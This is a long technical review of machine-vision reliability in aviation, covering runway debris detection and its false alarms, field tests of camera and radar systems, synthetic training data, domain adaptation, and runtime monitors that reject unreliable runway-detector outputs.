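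Training on clean pavement can also teach a network to ignore debris. FastFlow had learned to accept the tar used to repair cracks, and at one setting in the Cape May tests it missed a strip of rubber that resembled this tar. It also missed two chunks of asphalt lying on asphalt of the same colour.

Shaffer and colleagues photographed the clean runway at Atlantic City and trained their network on those images before they put out any debris, so the test does not show that a network trained at one airport will work at another. They recommend training a separate network for each runway, because paint, asphalt colour and weathering differ between runways. Munyer and colleagues claim nearly the opposite, on less evidence.

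One of the Cape May tests came closer to using unfamiliar pavement. The team trained the network on three smaller areas of the airport, then ran it on the full runway. About 1,737 of the 2,646 overlapping crops in each photograph (66%) contained a false alarm. The comparable share was 43% at Atlantic City, where the team tested the network on the same runway it had trained on. The two runways also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of how unfamiliar pavement affects false alarms.

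### When clean pavement looks like debris

In their first round of tests, Shaffer and colleagues counted false alarms by background. These are the results for a camera pointing straight down:

| Background | Pictures with a false alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grey pavement | 56 of 237 | 24% |
| Black pavement | 7 of 23 | 30% |
| Yellow paint | 28 of 47 | 60% |
| White paint, mostly chipped | 32 of 35 | 91% |

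Cracks, tar patches, grass growing through the pavement and lights set into the runway also caused false alarms. Shaffer and colleagues attribute most of these to a shortage of such features in the training images. Adding images of the grass beside the runway, which they had left out at first, cut the false alarms at Atlantic City by about a quarter. They think the varied texture of grass trained the network not to flag irregular features such as cracks and worn paint.

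Some alarms were hard to classify. FastFlow flagged crumbling pavement and loose pieces of asphalt that had not yet broken away. These were not debris, but an inspector might want to know about them.

A runway also changes after the network has trained on it, partly because aircraft leave rubber where they touch down. Shaffer and colleagues expect a network to need new clean images after repainting, resurfacing, ordinary wear and seasonal changes, but they did not measure how much each change raises the false-alarm rate. They flew only by day in fair weather, and expect that wet pavement would also require more training.

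Even with grass added and a filter to remove small, uncertain detections, 16.9% of crops still had false alarms. Each photograph covers about 16 by 11 metres, so nearly 500 are needed for the whole runway at Atlantic City. If each photograph is divided into 704 crops that barely overlap, one pass over the runway would flag roughly 58,000 squares of pavement, each half a metre wide. Many would belong to the same crack or painted line, but the FAA's specification allows only one false alarm per day for a system with cameras. At four minutes per photograph, one computer would need about 32 hours to process the runway, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

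### False alarms when debris is rare

The hypothetical detector from the first section raises an alarm on 95% of images with debris and 1% of clean images. If one image in 10,000 contains debris, it raises about 105 false alarms for each correct one.

If new asphalt raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, then among a million images the detector still finds debris in 95 of the 100 that contain it, but it also produces 49,995 false alarms, about 526 for each correct alarm. Recall is unchanged, so a test that uses only images with debris could miss the problem.

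| False-alarm rate on clean images | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 |
| 1% | 105 |
| 5% | 526 |
| 16.9% | 1,779 |

The last row combines the measured rate from Atlantic City with the invented frequency of debris. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on at most about one clean image in 10,000.

Looking again does little when the cause is permanent, because a chipped marking will trigger the same alarm on every pass. Shaffer and colleagues suggest letting staff mark such places as safe. This would work for a light fitting, but the system might then miss a bolt that later lands beside it. The researchers also expect a person to check each flagged image before anyone drives onto the runway. The FAA's limit applies only to false alarms that send staff out to remove something, so a system can meet it if a person rejects the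 others on a screen. That person would have to stay attentive through hundreds of empty images for every real object.

### Field assessments of cameras and radar

A University of Illinois team assessed several commercial debris detection systems for the FAA between 2007 and 2010. Herricks, Lazar and colleagues (2012), in *Performance Assessment of an Electro-Optical-Based Foreign Object Debris Detection System*, tested iFerret, which uses cameras on towers beside the runway. They placed black, grey and white golf balls on a runway and a taxiway at Chicago O'Hare.

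| Conditions at O'Hare | Golf balls placed | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement, all tests | 1,200 | 94% |
| Daylight, taxiway only | 270 | 100% |
| Night | 660 | 90% |
| Wet pavement | 162 | 83% |
| Snow or ice, taxiway only | 192 | 96% |

On wet pavement the system missed 17% of the balls, nearly three times the share it missed on dry pavement. This is one of the few direct measurements of a weather shift in debris detection, but the effective sample is small because the balls lay in lines of three. If each line counts as one observation, the margin of error on the wet result is about 18 percentage points. The high score on snow may partly reflect the test location, since results were generally better on the taxiway than on the runway. On snow and ice, the cameras found every black and grey ball but only 88% of the white ones.

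At Singapore's Changi Airport, the same system found 97% of 1,194 balls at distances of up to 300 metres. The results from these two airports with different climates are encouraging, but in each test the cameras scanned the empty pavement just before the team put out the balls. The software also predates the neural networks discussed above, so its scores may not apply to them.

Radar does not depend on light or pavement colour. Herricks, Woodworth and colleagues (2011), in *Performance Assessment of a Radar-Based Foreign Object Debris Detection System*, tested the Tarsier radar at Providence, Rhode Island, from June 2007 to March 2008. The radar detected 98% of the standard targets on dry pavement, and in bad weather it detected all targets of the type its manufacturer had specified. The same team also assessed a hybrid radar-camera system and a vehicle-mounted radar.

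Both iFerret and Tarsier found every object in a further test with the ten kinds of debris on the FAA's list. However, the manufacturers had selected the particular objects, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the systems detect debris that nobody selected.

Evidence from real debris is less precise but more relevant. FAA (2023), in a letter to Congress, cites two comparisons that each lasted at least a year. Staff collected more debris from runways with a detection system than from a runway that people inspected only by eye. A notable share of the systems' detections were wildlife. The comparisons suggest that the systems catch things people miss, but they don't show how much both miss, because nobody knows how much debris was there.

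Cost has limited the use of detection systems installed on runways. Munyer and colleagues cite a cost of $1.71 million to equip one runway at Boston Logan in 2013. Drones and ordinary cameras are appealing in large part because they cost less.

### Current airport trials

Most public information about the current trials comes from announcements. The trial most relevant to distribution shift is at Zagreb, where inspectors use a mobile app to photograph and label debris for a dataset specific to their airport. *Pilot Zagreb Airport*, a page by SEISMEC, the European project behind the trial, describes the detection software as still in development and gives no detection rate. Collecting local images fits Shaffer and colleagues' advice to train for each runway, but using the detector at another airport may require collecting and labelling images there too.

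Since the summer of 2026, Berlin's airport has been testing Roboxi, a Norwegian start-up's vehicle that looks for debris and sucks it up. The trade site airliners.de published a video of it, *Dieser Roboter saugt gefährliche Fremdkörper von der Startbahn* ("This robot sucks dangerous foreign objects off the runway"), but the accompanying article contains no measurements of how much debris the vehicle finds or misses.

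Staff at Pittsburgh's airport are assessing whether a system from the Canadian company Illuminex AI can complement their inspections, according to the airport's news service (Lagiovane, 2026, *PIT's xBridge Program Helps Advance AI-powered Solution for Airfield Safety*). The company presents the system as an aid to inspectors, not a replacement (FOD News, *AI-Powered FOD-AI System Goes Live at Pittsburgh International in Real-World Airfield Trial*).

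AIN (2026) reports that Skylark Labs, a Californian start-up, has begun installing fixed cameras at major Indian airports and says they eliminate the need for manual inspections. The FAA concluded in 2023 that no automated system could yet replace its required manual inspections, partly because inspectors check signs, painted markings and the condition of the pavement as well as looking for debris.

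## Can better training data and methods close the gap?

Better training data can recover much of the accuracy that a detector loses under shift, if someone anticipates the shift. The clearest runway experiment is in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, by Chigot, Wilson and colleagues. Their detector had an average precision of 15 on real night images when they trained it only on real daytime images. Adding simulated images, half of them night scenes, raised this to 43. The improved detector scored 67 on daytime images, so a large gap remained.

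### Realistic simulation and varied simulation

A flight simulator can show a runway at night, in snow or from a dangerous angle without risking an aircraft. It also labels every image automatically, using the runway's position in the simulated scene. Simulation therefore suits covariate shifts, such as a change of light, weather or camera. It helps with semantic shift only if someone has modelled the unfamiliar object.

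Engineers who aim for photorealism assume that the simulator reproduces the features the network will use, which may differ from those a person notices. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues cite evidence in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) that simulated images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are less varied.

Domain randomisation trains a network on simulated images that vary so widely in light, texture, background and camera position that a real image should be just one more variation. The simulated images don't need to be realistic. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes an early version that could generate hundreds of thousands of random, unrealistic textures. A network trained this way can't rely on any particular texture, so it has to use other cues, such as shape.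 The method assumes that the variations cover real conditions and that the randomised features don't matter for the task. Runway markings, for example, follow common standards, so randomising them would teach a detector to ignore a useful cue.

Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found that making training images more varied often helps a detector work on real images more than making them more realistic does. This is consistent with the benefit Bougacha and colleagues found from mixing five image sources.

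*Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues, 2021) investigated which variations matter most for runways. The researchers trained detectors on simulated images of Lisbon's airport at 2 p.m. under a clear sky, then tested them with one condition changed at a time. Changing the airport affected AP far more than changing the time of day, the clouds or the aircraft's orientation. At Hamad International Airport in Qatar, AP fell to a fraction of its Lisbon value. Adding images of Lisbon in other weather would therefore have addressed the smaller problem. However, the simulations included no fog and no times outside 6:30 to 19:00, so the ranking does not cover the hardest conditions.

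### Altering the images one already has

Augmentation makes new training images from existing ones by changing the brightness, adding blur or noise, or rotating and cropping. It addresses covariate shifts that resemble these changes, provided the label stays correct or software can adjust it. It cannot add information that the original image lacks. For example, a darkened daytime photograph is a poor substitute for a night image because it doesn't show the runway lights switched on.

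Some methods change an image's style more thoroughly. One splits the image into waves of different frequencies, whose positions (phase) mostly determine the layout and whose strengths (amplitude) mostly determine the appearance. Mixing the strengths from two images changes the colours and textures but leaves the objects where they were, so the bounding boxes stay valid. MixStyle, another method that Hofmeijer and colleagues review, similarly mixes the averages and spreads of two images' features inside the network.

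A generative model can also redraw a simulated image to look like a photograph. Lindén and colleagues tried this on street scenes, where they had enough real images, and found no clear benefit. Compared with unaltered simulated images, AP fell from 47.17 to 46.19 on one real dataset and rose from 63.41 to 63.63 on another. In some redrawn images, cars had merged into the pavement. A box around a car that is no longer recognisable is a wrong label, so redrawing can remove the main advantage of simulation, its accurate labels.

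For debris, the usual approach is to cut out objects and paste them onto other backgrounds. In *Randomize to Generalize*, Farooq, Aafaq and colleagues (2023) combined 1.81% of the objects in their training data with 29 runway backgrounds and applied many random alterations to make 2,227 images. Retraining on these raised detection accuracy from 41% to 92% on 800 images that differed from the original training data. Because they used so few objects, most of the gain probably came from the new backgrounds and alterations. The test covered ten common categories of debris, so it does not show that the detector would find an unfamiliar kind of object.

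Pasted debris also has to be the right size. *Airport-FOD3S* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates images from text prompts, to create pictures of debris and airports. When the model drew whole scenes, the debris was far too large relative to the people and aircraft, so the researchers mainly pasted single objects into airport images. They divided the relevant part of the camera's view into 64 blocks and calculated how many pixels an object of a given length should cover in each. Software then smoothed the objects' edges and matched their lighting to the scene. A detector trained on the enlarged dataset, with a new rule for matching boxes to objects, reached an mAP of 86.95%. The size calculation depends on the camera's position and tilt, so it would have to be redone for another airport. The diffusion model can draw new kinds of debris, but only those that someone thinks to request.

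### Aligning simulated and real objects

A detector's earlier layers turn an image into features, which are lists of numbers that the later layers use to find objects. If real runways produce different features from simulated ones, what the later layers learned from the simulation may not apply. Alignment methods penalise this difference during training. They address covariate shift and assume that the same features should lead to the same answer in both domains.

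The classic form of adversarial domain adaptation trains a second network to tell from the detector's features whether an image is simulated or real, and trains the detector to produce features that don't reveal the difference. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite limited gains from this in object detection. Objects fill only a small part of most images, so the method mostly aligns the backgrounds.

*Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues, 2023) instead aligns the objects themselves, using labelled images from both domains. For a simulated car, CARE averages the features of the real cars it is compared with, giving each a weight that falls exponentially with its squared distance from the simulated car. It then finds the simulated car closest to this average and applies a high penalty if that is not the car it started with. Training thus pushes each simulated car towards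 real cars that resemble it.

On real street scenes, a detector scored an mAP of 41.8 when trained only on simulated images and 62.1 when trained only on real ones. Mixing the two gave 64.8, training on simulated images and then real ones gave 66.4, and CARE gave 68.1. Most of CARE's improvement over real images alone could therefore be achieved without alignment. Prabhu and colleagues also state that their mathematical justification requires every kind of real image to be possible in the simulation. A type of runway lighting that the simulation can't produce would violate this requirement.

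Small differences between alignment methods should be interpreted with caution. *Align and Distill* (2024) found that the published results of two leading methods were not comparable because their implementations, and even their test labels, differed. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) adds that these methods use images from the new domain before the test. A good score therefore doesn't show how the detector would perform in a domain it had no access to.

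### The Airbus experiment with simulated nights

Chigot and colleagues, from Airbus and the engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO, compared plain mixing with alignment for runway detection. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports for training, and generated 10,000 more in the flight simulator X-Plane 12, covering 199 airports worldwide, including those 19. They made two versions of the simulated set, one with only daytime images and one in which half the images showed night.

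They tested on 200 real day images and 200 real night images from eight further airports, none of which appeared in any training set. No detector was trained on real night images. All used the same Faster R-CNN design and started from a network pretrained on COCO, a general collection of photographs. AP is again averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

| Training images | Day AP, simulated images all by day | Day AP, simulated images half at night | Night AP, simulated images half at night |
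|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.60 | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Simulated only | 59.04 | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.25 | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| Both, in equal shares | 64.01 | 64.73 | 42.00 |
| Equal shares plus alignment | 63.66 | 67.50 | 43.75 |

The real-only detector used no simulated images, so its day score is the same in both columns.

By day, combining real and simulated images clearly worked better than using either alone. At night, adding the real images to the simulated ones raised AP by only 0.16 points, probably because all the real images showed daytime. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that even a few real images often improve a detector trained on simulated ones, but in this experiment the real images helped only in the conditions they showed.

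The alignment method, an adapted form of CARE, scored 0.73 points higher than random mixing by day and 0.37 higher at night when the simulated set included night images, but 1.59 lower when it did not. These differences are too small to interpret with confidence, because Chigot and colleagues give only one score per method, with no measure of how much it would vary between training runs, and the 200 images from eight airports contain many similar views.

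CARE also requires equal shares of real and simulated images at each training step, which in itself seems to lower the detector's scores. Training ran for 10,000 steps of eight images. Random mixing used each real image about seven times, while equal shares used each about 40 times. The real images are repetitive, so the extra passes may have encouraged overfitting. When the simulated set included night images, alignment added 2.77 points by day and 1.75 at night compared with equal shares alone. These gains were slightly larger than the losses from equal shares. Without simulated night images, alignment lowered the day score by a further 0.35 points.

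The training set contained no real night runways, so alignment could only bring simulated night runways closer to real daytime ones. That may help the network respond to the runway's shape in any light, but it does not correct errors in how X-Plane renders runway lights.

The experiment leaves open what caused the improvement at night. The simulated-only detector was trained on night images, but it also had ten times as many images, about ten times as many airports and more accurate labels than the real-only one. Software had calculated the real labels from GPS positions, which can introduce errors. The paper doesn't give a night score for the detectors trained on simulated daytime images, which would have separated the effect of night images from the rest. The night images probably account for most of the gain. The simulated daytime images were about as useful as the real ones by day, so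 their other advantages are unlikely to have added 28 points at night.

Even the best detector scored 23.75 AP points lower at night than by day. The simulated nights may look too different from real ones, or runways may simply be harder to outline at night. Testing the detector on simulated night images would help distinguish these explanations, because if it did well, the simulator would be the likelier problem. AP does not show how many runways the detector missed and how many it found with a loosely fitting box, which matters for a landing system. Labelling a few hundred real night images for training seems the most promising next step, given how much real daytime images improved daytime detection.

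Lindén and colleagues had found a much smaller benefit from simulation. Training on simulated images before real videos of landings at Stockholm Skavsta raised AP from 78.53 to 79.47, but the difference was not statistically significant. They trained and tested on the same airport, where real training images are most useful, and predicted a larger gain on unfamiliar runways. The daytime results of Chigot and colleagues fit that prediction.

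The effect of training order is less clear. In *FOD-S2R*, Vashist, Saadiyean and colleagues (2025) tested both orders on debris in a replica of an aircraft fuel tank. The paper's text reports the higher mAP (0.740 against 0.712) for training on simulated images first, but its table reports it for training on real images first. With a second detector, the two orders differed by only about one point. The real images came from a single fixed camera, so the experiment provides little evidence about other tanks and even less about runways.

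### Fine-tuning large pretrained models

Some vision models, such as CLIP, which learns to match images with text, are trained on far more varied images than an airport or aircraft maker could collect. Engineers can fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on a smaller set of images for their own task. Fine-tuning such a model mainly addresses covariate shift. It assumes that the original training covered the new conditions and that fine-tuning preserves what the model learned about them.

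Fine-tuning often fails to preserve a pretrained model's robustness. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning makes models like CLIP less robust, and that existing remedies help only partly and not for every network design. *Few Shots Text to Image Retrieval* (2026) treats the problem as well known. For example, suppose a pretrained model recognises runways by their markings in daylight and by their lights at night. Fine-tuning it on daytime images would reward the use of markings, and nothing in the new data would stop its response to lights from fading.

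*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a milder result. Accuracy on shifted images rose early in fine-tuning, then levelled off below accuracy on ordinary images and declined slightly late in training. The two findings are compatible because a model must first learn the new task, so its accuracy on shifted images can rise while it loses some of its original breadth. The choice of fine-tuning images also mattered. Models fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, the kind closest to the original training data, scored about 64% on shifted images, compared with 73% for models fine-tuned on infographics.

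One precaution is to change less of the model, for example by training small added modules, called adapters, and leaving the original network intact. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on images deliberately altered to cause mistakes. Their deeper layers had overfitted to the kinds of objects in the fine-tuning data, and the paper recommends changing mainly the early layers. This advice conflicts somewhat with a result Hofmeijer and colleagues cite, that detectors trained on real images differed from those trained on simulated images mostly in their later layers. If that holds for runways, the layers that most need real images are also the ones where fine-tuning does the most damage.

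There is less evidence on detectors. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that some detectors pretrained on massive datasets do well under shift, but that performance drops substantially when they train on smaller ones. The Airbus detector was pretrained on COCO, yet its performance still collapsed at night after fine-tuning on real daytime images, although COCO is much smaller than the datasets used to train CLIP. As of November 2026, *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) still describes testing fine-tuned models systematically as an open challenge. An engineer who fine-tunes a large model for runways therefore cannot rely on the original model's results and has to measure accuracy under shift again.

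### Adapting a detector in operation

All these methods are applied before the detector enters service. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting the detector during use, based on the unlabelled images it encounters, so it could respond to covariate shifts that nobody foresaw. For example, a runway detector in haze might recalculate the averages it uses to scale its features, or train on its own confident detections as if they were labels. This approach assumes that recent images represent the conditions ahead and that the detector's outputs are good enough to learn from.

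A model that trains on its own detections can reinforce its mistakes. Daedalean's system once mistook a river with two bridges for a runway. If it had trained on that detection, it might have become more likely to repeat the error. A related problem is that some methods keep the adapted model close to the original, which does harm if the original fails in the new conditions. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes loosening this tie when the original model's outputs become uncertain, but this offers no protection when that model is confidently wrong.

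Adaptation can also make a model worse on average. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) tested a method that adjusts only the final classification step. Across 307 combinations of models and data, applying it every time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.35 points compared with no adaptation. Applying it only when an automatic check passed raised accuracy by 1.69 points. The check catches adjustments that have clearly failed, but it can't predict how much a sound one will help.

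The extra computation also takes time. *Tempora* (2026) identifies three failures under time pressure: the system misses images, delivers predictions too late or makes harmful updates. Daedalean's computer was too slow in sharp turns even without this extra work.

Adaptation in flight also conflicts with the way engineers justify approval, which is to test a particular network and argue from the results that it is safe. Hoeffding's bound, for example, requires them to fix the network before the test. After the first update in flight, the aircraft carries an untested network. Two aircraft that began with identical software would start to differ as they flew different routes, and engineers investigating an error would have to reconstruct every update that led to it. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that errors can accumulate, and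 that someone must define when the system should return to an earlier state.

Freezing the network's weights does not fully solve this. If the output for one image depends on earlier images, engineers have to test the adaptation procedure on whole sequences, such as an hour over dark sea followed by a brightly lit airport. There are far more possible sequences than conditions.

Another option, described by Hofmeijer and colleagues, is to keep the detector fixed and use a diffusion model to redraw each new image so that it resembles the training images. The approval would then have to cover the diffusion model too, because it could remove a real obstacle or draw a runway that isn't there.

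For a landing system, it seems safer to adapt the detector on the ground. Engineers can record images in service, label them, retrain the detector and release it as a new fixed version after repeating the tests, including those under distribution shift. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) proposes continuously evaluating a model's performance for less critical uses, which could indicate when a new version is due. This process takes time, so the first aircraft to meet the new conditions still has to fly with the old detector.

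## Can the system recognise unfamiliar images in operation?

A detector that stays fixed in flight cannot adapt to an unfamiliar image, but a second component, called a runtime monitor, can check the detector's input and output and reject predictions that seem unreliable. In the most direct published test on runways, three monitors together cut the share of images with an unnoticed error from 20.2% to 10.5%. They did this by rejecting 40.8% of all images, including many that the detector had handled correctly (about three quarters of those rejected).

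### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues, who ran this test, divide monitors into three kinds. An ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain. An OOD monitor checks whether the image resembles the training images. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks for signs that the detector is wrong about the current image, whether or not the image is familiar.

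Researchers use these names loosely. Many methods published as OOD detection examine values inside the detector. Dario and colleagues class these methods as OMS monitors because an odd internal value can come from an unusual image or from a network that misreads an ordinary one, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

The ODD monitor is a list of rules about position and attitude. The aircraft must keep to LARD's limits of 3 nautical miles and 4 degrees to either side, and must also be at least 0.08 nautical miles (150 metres) from the runway and on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees. Roll and yaw may not exceed 10 degrees to either side, and the nose may point at most 8 degrees down. Other sensors supply these numbers, so the check doesn't need the image, and engineers can verify it like ordinary software.

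The rules can only cover conditions that something on board measures. The ODD in this experiment also requires daylight and clear weather, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor ignored that part. The monitor also needs a position from a source such as GPS, but satellite signals can fail, which is one argument for landing by camera. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a similar check for Daedalean's system that needs only a rough position. Flight tests at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), described in *Ensuring Safety of Machine Learning Components Using Operational Design Domain* (2023), indicated that monitoring the ODD can support both performance and safety.

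The OOD monitor reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Dario and colleagues adapted it from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*. It works in three steps:

1. Software calculates the four numbers for every training image and fits a curve (a beta distribution) to each.
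2. Engineers cut off the extremes of each curve, for example the outermost 1%, which gives a lower and an upper limit.
3. In operation, the monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers is outside the limits.

This check catches a dark or washed-out image, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values because it tests each number separately. It is also nearly useless against unfamiliar debris. A bolt six pixels across changes at most 36 pixels out of several million, so none of the four numbers changes noticeably.

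The OMS monitor sets limits on the detector's activations, the values its layers calculate on the way to an answer. Engineers run the detector on the training images and record the last layer's activations for every correct detection. An algorithm sorts these records into groups and finds the lowest and highest value of each activation in each group. In operation, the monitor accepts a detection only if all its activations fall within the limits of at least one group. For example, suppose there are only two activations, and in one group the first ranges from 2 to 5 and the second from −1 to 3. A new detection with the values 4 and 6 is outside that group's limits, so the monitor rejects it unless it fits within another group's limits.

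### Results on unseen runways

Dario and colleagues trained a small detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 simulated LARD images of 22 runways, all within the ODD. They tested it on 2,212 simulated images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or returned a false box, and a box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 to be correct. The detector erred on 20.2% of the test images.

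They then measured the effect of each monitor. The residual hazard is the share of all images on which the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts the result. The availability cost is the share of all images on which the detector is right but the monitor rejects the result. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
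|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The detector was right on 79.8% of the images, so an availability cost of 31.1% means the three monitors discarded about 39% of its correct results.

The last column shows how well each monitor identified images on which the detector was wrong. Random rejection would give an error rate of 20.2% among the rejected images, the same as in the whole set. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than that. Only the OMS monitor was clearly selective, with an error rate almost twice that of random rejection. Together, the three monitors caught errors on 9.7% of all images, compared with 8.2% if the same number had been rejected at random. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted.

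The monitors' combined safety gain came close to the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement one another. This evidence is weak, because three monitors that rejected images independently and at random, at the same rates, would also have a combined gain close to the sum of their separate gains.

The ODD monitor deserves a more lenient judgement because its purpose is to keep the system within conditions that engineers have agreed to support. It should reject an image from outside the landing cone even if the detector gives a correct result. The detector was nearly as accurate outside the cone, where 78% of its results were correct, as inside it, where 80% were. Inside the cone, the other two monitors rejected 24% of the correct results and 33% of the errors.

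The OOD monitor rejected 19.1% of the test images. Its limits cut off 1% at each end of four curves, so it should reject at most about 8% of the training images. The test runways therefore seem to look noticeably different from the 22 training runways, but this difference was only weakly related to whether the detector succeeded.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. They assess each image separately, but a landing system can tolerate a few rejected frames if it accepts the next one. How much this helps depends on whether rejections are isolated or come in long runs. A runway with unusual surroundings would probably trigger the same limits throughout the approach.

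### Noise, blur and fog

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react. These are some results for the OOD monitor alone:

| Images | Detector wrong | Wrong and accepted | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 16.1% | 19% |
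| Strong noise | 81.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 19% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 95% |

Under strong noise, the monitor caught every error because it rejected every image, including the 18.4% on which the detector was right. Rejecting everything is acceptable when the camera is broken, since a system that is wrong about four times out of five should stop giving guidance.

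Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about as many images as it had without any blur. The detector was wrong on 31% of the rejected images, compared with 38.6% of the whole set, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught slightly more errors. The monitor probably missed the blur because all four numbers stayed within their limits. Random noise adds edges everywhere and defocus removes them, but frosted glass mainly displaces neighbouring pixels, which spoils the outline of a distant runway but may leave the total amount of edges much the same. Adding the OMS monitor reduced the accepted errors from 32.7% to 27.5% of the images.

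In strong fog, the detector was still right on 70.7% of the images, but the OOD monitor rejected 94% of those correct results. Dario and colleagues accept such rejections because corrupted images are rare in practice. This holds for sensor faults but less well for fog, which is common at some airports. The ODD excludes fog, so rejecting these images is formally correct. But if an operator later wanted to extend the ODD to hazy days, the monitor would restrict operation more than the detector would.

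The OMS monitor, the most selective one on unaltered images, did badly on noise. Under strong noise it caught errors on only 4.7% of the images and accepted errors on 76.9%. Dario and colleagues attribute this to its dependence on the network that the noise disrupts, and recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first. Missed runways probably contribute too, because the monitor examines the activations behind each box the detector returns, and a missed runway may leave no box to examine. Even on unaltered images, the published precision and recall imply an average of 0.9 boxes per image, so at least about a tenth of the images had none. The monitor must have accepted most of these, since it caught errors on only 4% of the images.

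### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions. Recognising unfamiliar images is only a substitute for that goal. To test how good a substitute it is, they combined 27 sets of shifted images with two image classifiers and simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Because the simulation used the record of which images were shifted, it rejected all of those and accepted all the ordinary ones.

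Even this ideal detector missed some errors, because the classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary images. When the shifted images showed new kinds of objects, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases. It missed a larger share under covariate shift, where it also rejected many correct predictions. For example, doubling the brightness of small photographs lowered a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejects all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar discards four correct answers for every wrong one. There is also no obvious brightness at which the photographs become unfamiliar, since accuracy keeps falling as they get brighter, to 55% and then 38%.

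The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got a different ranking for catching errors than for recognising shifted images. A set of activation limits, like the one in the runway experiment, was clearly the most cautious monitor only when they scored it on errors. They also improved the limits by leaving out misclassified training images when setting them, because these images are often outliers that widen the limits. This simple change, which Dario and colleagues adopted, raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

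Later work has mostly accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the image is familiar. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, agree but keep the types of shift as a checklist for testing. A monitor may catch errors from one cause and miss those from another, so they want engineers to test it against every threat the safety analysis identifies.

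In debris detection, a monitor that rejects unfamiliar objects could do harm. A detector might draw a correct box around a crashed drone but label it a wrench. The box would still send someone to look, whereas rejecting the prediction would leave the drone on the runway. Detectors trained on clean pavement avoid this problem because they flag anything that looks different, but they also raise false alarms on chipped paint. Both errors occur because an object's unfamiliarity does not show whether it is dangerous.

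### Daedalean's score

Daedalean's landing system has a separate monitor for the network that outlines the runway in six numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues call it an OOD detector, although it relies on the network's outputs and would count as an OMS monitor in the scheme above. The outlining network is an ensemble of four networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each outputs a variance with its estimates. The monitor averages these variances, adds the variance among the four networks' estimates, scales the sum by what is typical for training images, and condenses the result into one score.

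Suppose the four networks place the runway's near end at 9, 10, 10 and 11 pixels, each with a predicted variance of 1. The variance among the four positions is 0.5, so the total variance is 1.5. If the positions are instead 2, 9, 11 and 18, with the same predicted variances, the total is 33.5, even though the average is still 10. The method depends on the four networks failing in different ways. Balduzzi and colleagues say that a complete assessment would have to study and justify this assumption.

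They set the threshold at 0.66 times the 99th percentile of the scores on training images, and report a recall of 96.4% and a precision of 98.6%. These results fit only if the positives are genuine runway images that the monitor accepted, not unfamiliar inputs as their text says, because a looser threshold, which rejects less, raised the recall to 99.1% and lowered the precision to 87.6%. On this reading, the monitor accepted 96.4% of the genuine images, and 98.6% of the images it accepted were genuine.

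The precision therefore doesn't directly give the share of unfamiliar images that passed, which also depends on how many there were. With equal numbers of genuine and unfamiliar images, about 1.4% of the unfamiliar ones would have passed, and with ten genuine images for each unfamiliar one, about 14% would have. The figures also somewhat overstate performance, because Balduzzi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best combination of precision and recall on these same images.

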